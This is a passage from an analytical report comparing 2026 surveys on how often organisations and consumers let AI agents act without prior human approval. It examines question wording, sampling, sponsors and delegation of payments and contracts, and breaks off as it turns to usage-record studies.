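Taken together, these surveys support the claim that blanket permission was rare among the people who answered. They don't show that a person approved every action in the remaining teams. The marketplace makes the difference concrete. Suppose its agent pays 100 refunds of under $50 each day without approval, while a supervisor approves every larger refund and every change of bank details. The agent takes 36,500 unapproved actions a year on refunds alone. Yet the company would land on the cautious side of nearly every question, if we stretch the ones about security and IT to cover customer service:

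| Survey | Figure | Where the marketplace would probably fall |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow | 6% let agents work for long periods without intervening | "Sometimes", with 19% of respondents |
| TCS | 10% allow unapproved decisions across several functions | Outside the 10%, since its agent works in one function |
| Darktrace | 14% let AI take some actions independently | "High" or "medium", depending on who answers |
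| Riverbed | 77% hesitate to let AI decide without approval | With the 77%, if the question brings bank details to mind |
| Gartner | 15% consider, pilot or deploy fully autonomous agents | Outside the 15% |
| Harvard Business Review Analytic Services | 6% fully trust agents with core processes | With the 43% who trust them with routine tasks |

The surveys also count people, while most of the risk depends on actions. In Stack Overflow's survey, only 6% of respondents gave the most permissive answer, "mostly", but the share of actions that go ahead without approval could be much higher. For a rough calculation, suppose that share is zero for respondents who answered "never", 20% for "rarely", 50% for "sometimes", 80% for "often" and 95% for "mostly". With these invented figures, if everyone's agents took the same number of actions, 32% of all actions would go ahead without approval.

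Some agents probably take more actions than others. A developer who stops to read each change gets through fewer changes in a day than one who leaves the agent running overnight. If agents in the "sometimes" group took twice as many actions as those in the first two groups, agents in the "often" group four times as many and those in the "mostly" group ten times as many, the unapproved share would rise to 59%. The 6% in the "mostly" group would then account for more than a quarter of all agent actions.

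Some indirect evidence suggests that heavy users of agents supervise each step less. In Stack Overflow's survey, 85% of people who ran several specialised agents used them daily, compared with 54% of those who ran a single agent. Someone running several agents has less attention for each one. But Stack Overflow didn't publish the autonomy answers separately for the two groups, so the link between heavy use and less supervision is a guess.

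The differences between 6%, 10%, 14% and 15% deserve little weight. The margin of error would be about 1.6 percentage points for a 10% result in a random sample the size of TCS's, and about 3.7 points for a 15% result in one the size of Gartner's. But business surveys seldom use random samples, and a change of wording could easily shift the results by more than either margin. Most of these surveys also went to people at sizeable organisations or in specialised technical jobs, so they provide very little evidence about a five-person business that connects an agent to its inbox and payment account.

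A survey's wording can even make it seem that most teams let agents act without approval. Help Net Security's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (2026) describes an Avanade survey of 3,600 decision-makers, more than half of whom said that AI systems in their teams either act within defined rules without routine review or finish whole processes with no human approval. The marketplace, with its $50 limit, could truthfully say the same.

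## Surveys in which unapproved action is common, and why the figures differ

In several surveys from 2026, more than half of respondents said AI in their organisation already acts without a person's approval. The highest figure is 70%, more than ten times the lowest figure from the cautious surveys. Most of that gap probably comes from differences in the questions rather than between companies. Some of the high figures include any company that lets an agent take one minor action alone, while most of the low ones count only companies that give agents something close to blanket permission. The surveys also differ in what they counted and whom they asked, and some asked about plans rather than current practice.

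### What "within defined rules" covers

The technology consultancy Avanade hired the research firm Vanson Bourne to interview 3,600 business decision-makers in August and September 2026. They all worked at companies with annual revenue above $500 million. Help Net Security gives the share who said that their teams' AI can act within defined rules without routine review, or can finish whole processes with no human approval:

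- Conversational AI and virtual agents: 59%
- Predictive analytics and machine learning: 56%
- Robotic process automation: 56%
- Natural language processing: 56%
- Standalone generative tools: 54%

Much of this isn't about AI agents, so a company could be in the 56% without having any. Robotic process automation usually means software that follows a fixed script, for instance to copy invoice numbers from one program into another. Companies let such scripts run unattended long before language models could use tools. A model that forecasts next month's sales may take no action.

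The five figures are also oddly close together. A fixed script and a chatbot that composes its own replies can go wrong in very different ways, so you would expect companies to supervise them differently. Some managers may have given a general impression of their team's AI instead of thinking about each type.

The question also combines two kinds of freedom. The Tribune's *Indian companies trust AI with greater autonomy* gives some of the separate answers for generative AI. Across all markets, 19% of managers said it completes defined processes from end to end without routine human approval, and 29% said it needs explicit approval before it acts. If the 19% is part of the 54%, the other 35% said only that it acts within rules without routine review. The remaining 17% gave some other answer, perhaps because their tools only make suggestions. Someone could report from the same data that 19%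 of managers let generative AI finish a process alone, that 54% let it act without routine review, or that 71% don't insist on explicit approval.

For the 35%, it would be more accurate to say that the AI received permission in advance, as the marketplace's agent does when the company lets it pay refunds under $50. Help Net Security's article instead opens by claiming that AI in large companies "has stopped waiting for permission". Managers might also interpret "routine" differently. If the marketplace reads a sample of the agent's refunds every week, one manager might call that routine review and another might not.

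A rule limits an agent only if something stops the agent from breaking it. In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, 38% of respondents said an action outside an agent's scope requires human approval, 24% said it must be logged, and 11% said their systems block it automatically. "Within defined rules" could therefore describe a refund cap that the payment software enforces, or one that the agent can exceed with only a log entry as a result.

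Avanade's averages also depend on where Vanson Bourne found its respondents. In India, 28% said that generative AI completes processes without routine approval, nine percentage points above the average for all markets. The survey covered 11 markets, and 1,400 of the 3,600 respondents were in Asia-Pacific, according to Gadgets Magazine's *79 PERCENT OF APAC FIRMS SAY AI SPENDING IS TOO INCREMENTAL* (2026). A different mix of countries would change the averages somewhat, but probably not enough to explain a fifty-point gap between surveys.

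### One action or every action

In an October 2026 survey by Illumio, which sells software for containing security breaches, 70% of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers said AI now makes decisions and takes actions that their organisations would have required a person to approve a year earlier. Help Net Security reported the survey in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*.

A company can count toward the 70% by dropping approval for one minor action, such as closing duplicate support tickets, even if a person still approves everything else. But a company that stopped requiring any approval two years ago, and has changed nothing since, could truthfully answer no. The figure therefore measures how many companies have loosened their rules, and is a poor guide to how much their agents can do without approval.

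In G2's *Buyers Want AI That Acts*, a study of 118 buyers, 67% required human approval before AI takes action. This could be compatible with Illumio's apparently opposite result, because a security team that approves nearly everything its AI does, but no longer approves duplicate tickets, might belong to both majorities. G2 recommends that companies authorise low-risk actions in advance and keep human authority over high-stakes decisions.

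The Cloud Security Alliance's survey is more useful here because one of its answers describes a graduated trust model:

| How the organisation runs its agents | Share |
|---|---|
| Autonomously for low-risk tasks, with human review of higher-risk actions | 53% |
| With a human in the loop for most tasks | 24% |
| Fully autonomously | 13% |

The data appear to be from the Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), a report commissioned by the security company Token Security. If respondents could choose only one answer, 66% let agents act alone on at least some tasks, and 13% let them act alone on everything. These two figures, from the same respondents, cover most of the range between the cautious surveys and the permissive ones. The answers don't quite isolate prior approval, since "human review" of a risky action might happen after it.

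Asking about specific actions avoids some of the confusion. Ivanti asked 1,500 IT professionals in six countries what AI does autonomously in their operations. Help Net Security reports that 52% said it adjusts performance settings, 50% that it isolates risky devices, 47% that it restarts services and 46% that it applies patches or fixes. At least 52% must therefore have reported one or more of these actions, and the share could be far higher if different teams automate different things. Yet 55% of respondents said they would never rely on AI without human review for high-severity incidents.

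At the other extreme, HFS Research and Altimetrik surveyed 505 senior executives at Global 2000 organisations, and HFS reports that only 7% operate with high autonomy in critical workflows. "Critical" excludes most of the routine work that Ivanti asked about. The largest group, 31%, uses AI to automate defined tasks with human oversight. Some of that oversight could easily be monitoring rather than approval, in which case those companies also allow unapproved actions.

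### What companies do and what they would allow

Caylent's *98% of Enterprise Leaders Would Let AI Agents Run Production* (2026) reports a survey of 200 senior leaders at organisations with at least 1,000 employees in the United States and Canada. The polling firm Censuswide conducted it for Caylent, which helps companies build and run software on Amazon's cloud. The 98% said there were specific conditions under which they would let agents make changes in production, the live systems that a business depends on.

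Almost anyone can agree to that, because respondents may set whatever conditions they like. Someone who insists that a human approve each change could be among the 98%. Campus Technology's *Agentic AI Moves from Pilot Phase to Production* lists approval gates as one of the guardrails, alongside automated tests and the ability to roll back a change. Caylent's own chief technology officer says that the remaining problems include "how every action gets approved". The 98% is better evidence that few leaders reject autonomous changes on principle than that most leaders want to abolish approval.

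In Caylent's survey, 119 of the 200 leaders (59.5%) said that their organisations already run agents autonomously in production. Campus Technology divides this into 36% who run agents within defined guardrails and 23.5% who have deployed them broadly across engineering and operations. Neither description mentions approval, so an agent that investigates a fault overnight and proposes a repair, but changes nothing until an engineer approves it, could reasonably count as "running autonomously".

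The kinds of work involved also make the 59.5% less alarming. The most common use was automated testing and quality checks, which 67.5% were piloting, deploying or evaluating, compared with 43% for agents that write and commit code autonomously. A wrong test result can waste an engineer's time, but it doesn't usually break anything for customers unless someone relies on it to release faulty software.

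Leaders were much more cautious when asked how an agent should handle an incident. Among them, 30.5% preferred that the agent only detect the problem and alert a human, and another 23.5% wanted it to attempt a repair that a human could override. Just 8.5%, or 17 people, preferred that the agent close the incident alone and let humans review it afterwards, which is the option closest to unapproved action on something that matters.

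In the Genpact and HFS survey, the nearly 80% who supervise their agents and the 22% who are comfortable with broad autonomy can overlap. An executive may be comfortable with autonomy in principle and still approve actions because the company's processes aren't ready. Genpact's *92% of Executives Say Agentic AI Will Fundamentally Change Business Operations* (2026) reports that 33% named unready processes as the top obstacle to adoption.

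News coverage sometimes presents willingness to allow unapproved action as current practice. Help Net Security reports that roughly three in ten organisations in Illumio's survey "would let" an agent run a security investigation or change a production environment with nobody checking. TechRadar's *Report claims AI is recommending risky security moves* reports that 32% "let" AI conduct investigations and 29% "permit" it to deploy code changes. TechRadar's wording implies that nearly a third of organisations already do this, although some may only be open to the idea.

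### Counting agents instead of companies

Gravitee's *2.4 million AI agents operating at major firms with no human oversight* (2026) uses a different unit, the deployed agent. Gravitee, which sells software for managing and controlling agents, polled 750 chief technology officers and engineering vice-presidents in the United States and the UK. It reported that about 34% of deployed agents (2,445,553 of 7,239,650) are fully autonomous and can act without approvals.

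The 750 executives can't have supplied an exact count for every business in two countries, even though Gravitee reports the number of agents to the last digit. If all 7.2 million agents belonged to the executives' own companies, each company would have almost 9,700 on average. Gravitee presumably scaled up the executives' estimates to the wider economy, but its announcement doesn't explain how. The one-third share is probably more reliable than the totals, because it doesn't depend on how many companies there are. It still depends on technology chiefs knowing how many agents their staff have set up and agreeing on whether fifty copies of one program count as one agent or fifty.

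The announcement's title also refers to "no human oversight whatsoever", but its text describes agents that act without approvals. Like TCS's headline, the title doesn't account for monitoring and review.

A share of agents can be very different from a share of companies, and both can differ from a share of actions. Suppose there are 100 companies with 900 agents between them:

| Approval policy | Companies | Agents at each | Agents at each that never need approval | Total that never need approval |
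|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blanket permission | 10 | 20 | 20 | 200 |
| Some unapproved action | 50 | 10 | 2 | 100 |
| Approval for every action | 40 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

A survey that asks whether companies let agents do everything alone will report 10%. One that asks whether they let agents do at least some things alone will report 60%, which includes the companies that let them do everything. A survey that counts agents instead of companies will find that 300 of 900, or one third, run without approval. The 10% resembles TCS's finding, the 60% resembles Caylent's, and the one third resembles Gravitee's. The figures differ even though the companies answered honestly and did not change how they use AI between surveys.

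Counting actions would produce another figure. If each agent that never waits for approval takes five times as many actions as each of the others, those agents account for 1,500 of every 2,100 actions, or 71%. A newspaper could accurately report either that one company in ten gives its agents blanket permission or that seven in ten agent actions have no prior approval.

One heavy user can also distort a count of agents. If a single company with blanket permission in the example had 1,000 agents instead of 20, the unapproved share of all agents would rise from 33% to 68%, while the company figures would stay at 10% and 60%. A few very large deployments could have the same effect in a poll of 750 people, so Gravitee's figure of one third may reflect those companies more than a typical one.

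Adding 50 companies that have no agents lowers the share allowing some unapproved action from 60% to 40%, and the share giving blanket permission from 10% to about 7%. Caylent avoided this dilution because all its respondents were already exploring agents in engineering or operations. If only 60% of large companies were exploring agents this way, and no others ran agents autonomously, its 59.5% would correspond to about 36% of all large companies. Ivanti found a similar effect within its sample, where organisations with mature, large-scale AI reported autonomous actions at more than twice the rate of less mature ones.

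### Who answered and who paid

Most of the high figures come at least partly from people who may not operate the agents themselves. Avanade interviewed managers about their teams, Caylent and Illumio surveyed senior leaders and decision-makers, and the IT professionals in Ivanti's survey may include supervisors. A manager can easily think an agent works alone when an engineer is checking each step, or think somebody is checking when nobody is.

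Some evidence suggests that seniority affects the answers. Executives in Darktrace's survey reported high autonomy four points more often than respondents as a whole. In Riverbed's survey, technical specialists favoured supervision more than business and IT leaders did, and fewer of them expected autonomous IT to become their company's operating model (Help Net Security gives no figures for either difference). But four points is a small part of the gap between 14% and 70%. TCS and HFS Research also surveyed executives and got low figures, so seniority can't be the main explanation.

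Many respondents may not know which actions their agents take without approval. In Illumio's survey, 84% claimed visibility into how AI systems access data and systems, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes, so the others' answers are partly guesses. Among Avanade's respondents, 45% believed that their people use AI output without checking its accuracy or suitability, so a formal approval step at those companies might not involve much examination.

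Companies may also exaggerate how advanced they are. Veja's *Sua empresa é tão avançada em IA quanto diz?* reports that 79.6% of Avanade's 230 Brazilian respondents think their company publicly presents itself as more mature in AI than it is. The managers were describing public claims, but some of the same exaggeration could affect their survey answers. Across the whole survey, 77% described their teams as established, advanced or "AI-first", while 18% said they had really reshaped their teams' work around AI.

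The sponsors have commercial reasons to publicise high figures. Caylent and Avanade sell help with adopting AI, and hearing that most large companies are already doing it may reassure a hesitant customer. Illumio, Gravitee and Token Security sell ways to control AI, so they benefit when unsupervised agents look common and dangerous. Gravitee released its figures to promote a documentary about taking back control of agents.

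Sponsors influence a survey mostly through the questions they choose and the answer they put in the headline. Caylent could have led with the 8.5% who preferred fully autonomous incident handling, and readers would have got the opposite impression. A commercial interest doesn't mean that the sponsors invented or altered any results, and it can accompany a low figure too, as it did for TCS.

### The main surveys side by side

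The table covers only surveys of current practice, so it leaves out Riverbed's question about hesitation, Gartner's about plans and Harvard Business Review Analytic Services' about trust. The surveys are listed roughly in order of result. Dates are those of the fieldwork where the organisers gave them, and otherwise of publication.

| Survey | What the question counted | Unit | Sample | Date | Result |
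|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow | Agents work for long periods without intervention | People who use agents | Probably about 650 of 1,100 developers and other professionals | April 2026 | 6% |
| HFS Research and Altimetrik | High autonomy in critical workflows | Organisations | 505 senior executives | Not stated | 7% |
| TCS | Unapproved decisions across several functions | Companies | 1,333 senior executives | November 2026 | 10% |
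| Cloud Security Alliance | Fully autonomous agents | Organisations | Not stated | April 2026 | 13% |
| Darktrace | AI takes some security actions independently | Security teams | Not stated | Not stated | 14% |
| Genpact and HFS Research | Humans keep final approval over most actions | Organisations | 545 senior executives | April 2026 | Nearly 80%, so about 20% don't |
| Gravitee | Agents that act without approvals | Agents | 750 technology executives | June 2026 | 34% |
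| Ivanti | AI takes a named routine action autonomously | IT professionals | 1,500 | June 2026 | 46–52%, by action |
| Avanade | AI acts within rules without routine review, or finishes processes without approval | Managers' teams | 3,600 decision-makers | August–September 2026 | 54–59%, by type of AI |
| Caylent | Agents run autonomously in production | Organisations already exploring agents | 200 senior leaders | August 2026 | 59.5% |
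| Cloud Security Alliance | Agents act alone on at least low-risk tasks | Organisations | Not stated | April 2026 | 66% |
| Illumio | AI takes actions that needed approval a year earlier | Organisations | 1,100 decision-makers | October 2026 | 70% |

Surveys report higher figures when their questions are easier to answer yes to. Every result of 14% or less involves long unattended work, several functions, critical workflows, full autonomy or a single overall rating for a security team, while every company result above 45% counts organisations in which AI does some things alone. Sample size makes little difference by comparison. If each survey's respondents were a random sample, the margin of error would be about seven points for Caylent's 200 respondents and less than two for Avanade's.

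The lower half of the table is probably more relevant to a company deciding how to supervise its own agent, because a graduated trust model belongs there. These respondents commonly let AI do some routine work without approval. The surveys are much weaker evidence of how much, because someone who automates one action gives the same answer as someone who automates a thousand.

### Whether approval is becoming rarer

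PYMNTS Intelligence, the research arm of the payments publication PYMNTS, ran the only one of these surveys that seems to have asked about autonomy in the same way twice. *Agentic AI Breaks Out of the Sandbox* (2026) reports that 98.3% of chief product officers refused to grant agents meaningful autonomy in August 2025 and 63.3% refused in November. The November survey covered 60 chief product officers at American companies with at least $1 billion in annual revenue.

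The percentages suggest that each survey had 60 respondents, in which case the number of refusals fell from 59 to 38. That drop is too large to be a fluke of sampling. If both groups were random samples, the 95% interval for the fall would run from about 22 to 48 percentage points. Surveys this small can therefore show that opinion moved, but not precisely how far.

The PYMNTS Intelligence survey supports few conclusions about individual industries. It reports that 30.8% of technology firms were ready to give agents full access, which matches 4 firms out of 13. The 95% interval for 4 out of 13 is roughly 9% to 61%.

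The two groups probably didn't contain the same firms, either. The November percentages fit a sample with 16 service companies, of which 4 were piloting or using agents. The August figure for service companies was 4.3%, which fits 1 company out of 23 but is impossible with 16, because a single company would be 6.3%. If the August survey had more service companies and fewer of some other kind, part of the change could come from the different mix of companies.

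The question was about willingness. Only 7 of the 60 companies were fully using agents in November, and another 7 were piloting them, so many of the 22 product chiefs who no longer refused had little or no experience of what they were agreeing to. PYMNTS also describes their willingness in terms of access, including to company directories, and access is a separate matter from approval.

Gravitee polled 750 technology executives twice, in December 2025 and again for its June 2026 release, but publicised a different measure each time. Gravitee's *AI agents blamed for security incidents at 9 in 10 healthcare firms* (2026) gives the share of agents that were unmonitored in the earlier poll, from 42% in healthcare to 50% in manufacturing. Open Source For You's *1.5 Million AI Agents At Risk* dates that poll to December. June's 34% concerns agents acting without approval, which may still be monitored,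 so the lower figure does not show that companies tightened their controls.

Gravitee's estimate of the number of agents rose from just over 3 million to 7.2 million. If that is roughly right, the number of unapproved actions could double while the share of agents that need approval stays the same. That would fit Genpact's larger survey, which found that AI's share of decision processes had more than doubled in a year.

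Illumio's 70% figure is the most direct evidence that companies have relaxed approval, but it relies on respondents remembering their rules from a year ago. The reported question also covers only loosening, so a company that stopped requiring approval for patches but started requiring it for database changes would count as having loosened its rules.

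## Surveys of which high-stakes actions organisations delegate

Most of the high survey figures are for routine work, such as restarting a service or answering within a script. They provide little information about payments and contracts, where a graduated trust model would normally require approval. A few surveys cover those actions specifically, but they show what organisations have delegated to agents more clearly than whether a person must still approve each action.

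### From searching documents to signing contracts

The accounting and consulting firm EY (2026) and the research company Oxford Economics surveyed 1,754 senior leaders in July and August 2026 and published the results on 3 December. The respondents were 1,606 executives and 148 senior government officials in 25 countries. All had at least moderate responsibility for AI, and their organisations already used agents and had annual revenue or budgets of at least $250 million.

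| What the organisation lets agents do | Share |
|---|---|
| Lower-risk internal tasks, such as searching or summarising documents | 83% |
| Customer-facing tasks | 60% |
| Make or approve material business decisions | 41% |
| Initiate financial transactions | 21% |
| Sign and execute contracts | 19% |

EY's announcement gives the transactions and contracts as examples of material decisions. "Material" usually means large enough to matter to the organisation as a whole, but respondents may have applied their own standard. For example, the marketplace's agent initiates a financial transaction every time it refunds $40, but a refund that small isn't material in the usual sense.

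"Make or approve" is also a confusing phrase in a discussion of human approval, because it covers cases such as an agent approving an employee's expense claim. The 41% therefore includes organisations where agents approve what people propose, which is the reverse of the usual arrangement.

EY's 41% is about four times TCS's 10%, although both surveys cover large organisations in the second half of 2026. EY left out organisations with no agents, and its question doesn't require the agents to work across several functions or without human approval. I expect these differences explain most of the gap.

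### Starting a payment and releasing it

Under the two-person rule for payments, "initiate" means only the first step, entering the payment. If the marketplace's agent prepares the monthly payment to a courier company and a supervisor releases it, the agent has initiated a financial transaction, and a person has approved it before the money is sent. The marketplace would give EY the same answer if the agent paid courier bills up to $500 alone and escalated larger ones, or if it paid every bill alone.

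International Business Times' *AI Agents Can Do Many Things, But Who's In Control?* (2026) opens its report on the survey by saying that businesses are giving agents the authority to move money. This statement fits the second and third versions of the marketplace but not the first. The 21% is probably close to an upper limit on the share of these organisations whose agents make payments without approval, because an agent that can do so normally has to be able to start the payment too.

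Signing a contract comes at the end of the process, so the 19% looks more like unapproved action. But a person may have approved the terms before the agent signed. A company might also let an agent sign a standard agreement with each new seller, using wording its lawyers have already settled. Nobody approves the individual contract then, but the agent can't choose the wording.

Between about one in five and two in five organisations let agents sign contracts, start transactions or both. The lower figure is right if every organisation that lets agents sign contracts also lets them start transactions, and the higher figure is right if none allows both.

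### Why more leaders trust agents than use them for payments

EY also asked about trust in agents to act without prior human approval, which is much closer to the definition of an unapproved action. It published the answers for two groups. The first is the 6% of organisations that say they can monitor most or all of their agents, and detect and recover from those agents' errors. EY calls this ability an "agentic chain of control".

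| Trust agents to act without prior approval on | The 6% with all three controls | Other organisations | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial transactions | 54% | 33% | About 34% |
| Regulatory filings | 46% | 24% | About 25% |

The average for transactions is about 34% (0.06 × 54% + 0.94 × 33%), close to the lower figure because only 6% of organisations have all three controls.

About 34% of the organisations trust agents to handle transactions without approval, but only 21% let agents initiate them at all. At least 13% therefore trust agents with transactions but don't delegate any to them. Their payment software may not work with agents, their auditors may insist on a human signature, or they may have started with other tasks. Some of the 21% presumably let agents initiate transactions without trusting them to act unapproved, which is a good reason to have a supervisor approve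 payments before they are released.

The published figures don't show how many organisations both delegate transactions to agents and trust agents to act without approval. The share is about 7% of the whole sample if organisations that delegate transactions are no more trusting than the rest, and 21% if they all trust agents to act without approval. The true share is probably somewhere between, since a company is more likely to connect an agent to its payments if its leaders trust the agent.

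Answers about trust also depend heavily on how the question is worded. In the 2025 Harvard Business Review survey, only 6% of respondents fully trusted agents with core processes, but Fortune (2025) reports that 72% of respondents thought the benefits of agentic AI outweighed the risks.

Better controls may make leaders more willing to drop approval, which would explain the gap between the 54% and the 33%. But leaders who already trusted agents may have deployed more of them and then needed tools to watch them. Experience with agents could also lead organisations both to add controls and to trust agents more. Suppose 60% of organisations with long experience of agents trust them with transactions, and 20% of newcomers do, whatever their controls. If 85% of the organisations with all three controls are experienced, compared with a third of the others, the two groups will report 54% and 33%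 even though the controls have no effect on trust.

The same person also answered both questions, so an optimist could have overstated both the controls and the trust. EY says that its results are self-reported and show correlation, not causation, and that it did not assess whether anyone's controls work. The 6% is only about 105 organisations. In a random sample, the margin of error on their 54% would be nearly ten points, so the gap would be real but its size rather uncertain. To test whether controls increase trust, researchers would have to follow the same organisations before and after they added controls.

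The survey's findings about organisations that have already delegated payments are more worrying. Agents can initiate transactions at 21% of organisations, but only 6% of organisations have all three controls, so at least roughly seven in ten of those that delegate payments lack one or more of the controls. Many of them will have some, since 52% of all respondents apply live monitoring to most or all of their agents and 65% say they can immediately halt an agent or revoke its access. Chief executives are less confident. International Business Times reports that fewer than half say their organisation can shut an agent down immediately. They may know less about the off-switch than the people who would use it, or the other respondents may be assuming that it works.

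### What 77% "of cases" means

*Bounded Autonomy*, from the software-review site G2, says in its summary that companies keep sensitive work "assistive-only", with human approval required in 77% of cases. A reader could easily misread cases as tasks and conclude that 23% of sensitive tasks go ahead without approval.

For sensitive work, 77% of respondents said that AI can support decisions but a person must approve them. Another 17% allow no autonomy at all in regulated or high-stakes settings, and 4% allow it within narrow bounds. About 94% of respondents therefore either require human approval or are stricter.

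This is far more cautious than EY's 34%, partly because the question asked about "sensitive" work, and people tend to call work sensitive because they wouldn't leave it to a machine. "Financial transactions" is a broader category, which includes small refunds as well as transfers that could ruin the company. G2 also reports that 42% let agents run core workflows unsupervised. Companies that are cautious about sensitive work could be among them, because a core workflow such as handling returns may be mostly routine.

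G2's percentages are too imprecise for fine comparisons. G2 gives the share that allows bounded autonomy in sensitive work as both 4% and 2%, and the share that reviews every output as both 39% and 36%. G2 seems to have sorted free-form answers into categories more than once, with slightly different results each time.

### Whether companies have written the line down

If nobody decides in advance which actions require approval, the engineer who connects the agent decides, perhaps without noticing. Two large surveys address this indirectly, but neither directly reports whether companies have a written list of those actions.

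In a Deloitte survey of 3,235 business and IT leaders in 24 countries, published in January 2026, 21% said their organisation had a mature governance model for agents. Deloitte says about 80% lack mature governance capabilities such as real-time monitoring, audit trails, and clear boundaries between the decisions agents can make independently and those that require human approval.

This result doesn't show that 80% of companies have no approval rules. A company with a careful list of actions that need a signature could reasonably call its governance immature because it has no audit trail. Another could call its governance mature because it has a committee and a policy document, even if the document doesn't cover actions such as refunds. In the same survey, 74% of respondents expected their companies to use agents at least moderately by 2027, so many will need approval rules soon if they don't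 already have them.

Dynatrace's *Autonomous operations hits an inflection point* surveyed 919 leaders responsible for developing and implementing agents, and 45% had difficulty drawing the line between autonomy and approval. That barrier came third, behind security and compliance concerns (52%) and the technical problems of managing agents at scale (51%). The 45% doesn't measure how many companies lack such a line, since a company that has spent months arguing over its tiers may be more likely to mention the difficulty than one that never tried to set them.

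Dynatrace also reports that 64% use both supervised and autonomous agents, while 13% use only fully autonomous ones. Most of these companies must therefore have some way to decide how much supervision an agent gets, even if it is only habit. They may decide this for whole agents rather than for single actions.

McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* finds the same lag using a different method. Its average maturity score for responsible-AI practices rose from 2.0 in 2025 to 2.3 in 2026, but governance and controls on agents lagged behind the rest.

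Organisations also need people capable of applying their written rules. In EY's survey, 62% said that capable human judgement covers most or all of their agents, but only 23% apply it consistently to every agent. EY's criteria for effective oversight include attention, information, authority to act and a tested process for exceptions. A rule that sends every transfer over $5,000 to a supervisor does not by itself meet any of these criteria.

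### What consumers let agents do with their money

Consumers face a simpler version of this choice because the money is their own. EY's *As AI moves from advice to authority, who defines its limits?* reports a survey of more than 18,000 people in 23 markets. In the previous six months, 16% had used AI that acts on their behalf without human intervention. Ten per cent had used agents to buy products, 11% let AI refill shopping carts and buy the contents, and 11% let it manage their finances and do banking tasks.

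The shares of people who delegate banking and shopping are almost equal, though banking would be much lower if stakes alone decided what people delegate. If the 11% who delegate banking are all among the 16% who use autonomous AI at all, about two-thirds of those users let it do some banking. Some people may just be comfortable with delegation in general. But "banking tasks" could also include an automatic transfer into savings every payday, which is hardly riskier than letting AI order dog food.

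Many people who bank with AI are probably using a feature of their own bank's app, and the figure is unlikely to mean that one person in nine has given an outside agent free use of a bank account. *Your AI agent could soon manage your money. What could go wrong?*, an opinion piece in The Business Times, reports that JPMorgan Chase and Citi have blocked or restricted third-party agents' access to accounts, and that the head of Singapore's financial regulator has urged people not to give agents their account details.

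EY also asked people who had not used autonomous AI about possible future uses, and whether they would prefer AI to act rather than assist or recommend:

| Task | Would prefer AI to act |
|---|---|
| Apply discounts at checkout | 36% |
| Contact customer service to fix a problem | 34% |
| Lock the doors and notify the authorities of unusual activity | 30% |
| Book doctor's appointments | 21% |
| Send an avatar to online meetings | 19% |

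The top of the list fits a graduated trust model, because a wrongly applied discount costs almost nothing, but the rest fits less well. Delegating a home alarm is more popular than delegating a doctor's appointment, even though people can cancel an appointment with a phone call and can't easily take back a false alarm once the police are on their way. In Canada, EY (2026) describes the tasks where comfort is strongest, including home security, as easy to review, reverse or correct, which is true of locks but less so of alarms. In an emergency, people may care more about speed than reversibility, since they could be asleep or abroad.

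Respondents are more cautious when asked general questions. TechRadar's *Trust is not keeping pace with technological capability* reports that 14% of UK respondents would be comfortable relying on fully autonomous AI, and 66% of the global sample told EY (2026) that human oversight remains essential.

The research firm Blackbox asked 1,050 consumers in mainland China, Hong Kong and Taiwan about approving AI agents' actions. Blackbox's *The Delegation Contract* reports that 77% prefer human approval before an agent acts, and 47% want to approve every financial transaction manually. Only one in ten is fully comfortable with agents acting independently, including on financial decisions.

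The word "every" probably explains why more people wanted approval for actions in general than for financial ones. At least 30% of respondents prefer approval before an agent acts but don't insist on it for every transaction, as you would expect from people who would accept a spending limit. Blackbox didn't report what limit they would choose.

Blackbox also asked what people would do if an agent made a costly mistake, such as booking a non-refundable hotel for the wrong date. More than half (55%) would keep using the agent but only for non-financial tasks, 31% would carry on as before, and 14% would stop using it. The majority's choice resembles an earned-autonomy scheme that demotes an agent on one skill and leaves the others alone. Respondents were guessing how they would react to a hypothetical mistake, and people who had actually lost money might be less forgiving.

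Sumsub, which commissioned the survey, sells identity checks, so it has an interest in the finding that 78% would trust a verified agent more. Its interest in the answers about approval is less obvious.

### Categories rather than amounts

Organisations and consumers both tend to be less willing to delegate serious actions to AI agents. EY's figures fall from 83% for internal searches to 19% for contracts. Groups with and without full controls both trust agents less with regulatory filings than with transactions.

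The fall may reflect opportunity as well as caution, because every large organisation has documents to summarise, while connecting an agent to a payment system takes months of work and somebody's permission. The lower trust in agents to handle filings also doesn't closely match how reversible filings are. A company can often correct a filing by submitting an amended one, but it may never recover a payment to a thief. Leaders may be thinking more about who would be held responsible for a false statement to a regulator.

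Answers to G2's survey suggest that many companies set limits by broad category. For regulated and safety-critical decisions, 67% allow AI only to assist, and 29% want autonomous decisions prohibited outright. For messages and commitments to customers and other outsiders, 62% let AI draft and have a person finalise, and 27% leave the work entirely to humans. The percentages are similar for the two categories, although a bad email to a customer usually does much less harm than a safety failure.

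None of the published answers separates a $40 refund from a $20,000 transfer, the distinction that matters most in an approval rule for payments. In a more useful survey, the same people would say whether an agent may pay $50, $5,000 or $500,000 without approval, and whether their answer changes if they can get the money back.

The way companies choose what to review is another reason to doubt that higher-stakes actions are the ones that need approval. In G2's study, 54% rely on exception-based review, in which a person steps in when something looks unusual, while just 7% reserve review for checkpoints at higher-stakes decisions. Costly actions are often unusual, but a competent thief will try to make them look routine. A fraudulent request to change a seller's bank details may look exactly like earlier genuine ones, and exception-based review would then let it through.

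## What usage records show about approval in practice

Survey answers depend on what people remember, know and are willing to tell. An agent's software keeps records as it runs, so a company can count how often a developer approved an action without having to ask her. But these records normally cover only one product or one company's customers, and a recorded click doesn't show whether the person read the request. They can also miss checks made in other software. If a supervisor at the marketplace checks a refund in the payment system, the company that supplies the agent's model won't have a record of it.

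The largest published study is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), which draws on two sources. The first is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, where the researchers could follow whole sessions. They divided each session into turns, each lasting from when the agent starts working until it stops. The second is the public API, through which other companies' software uses Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic can't reliably tell which API requests belong to the same piece of work, so it counted single tool calls there, such as one file edit or one refund.

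Privacy rules stopped the researchers from reading the underlying conversations, so Claude did much of the classification, including judging how complex each task was and whether a person was involved. The researchers could check its answers only against some internal data.

### Less approval and more interruption

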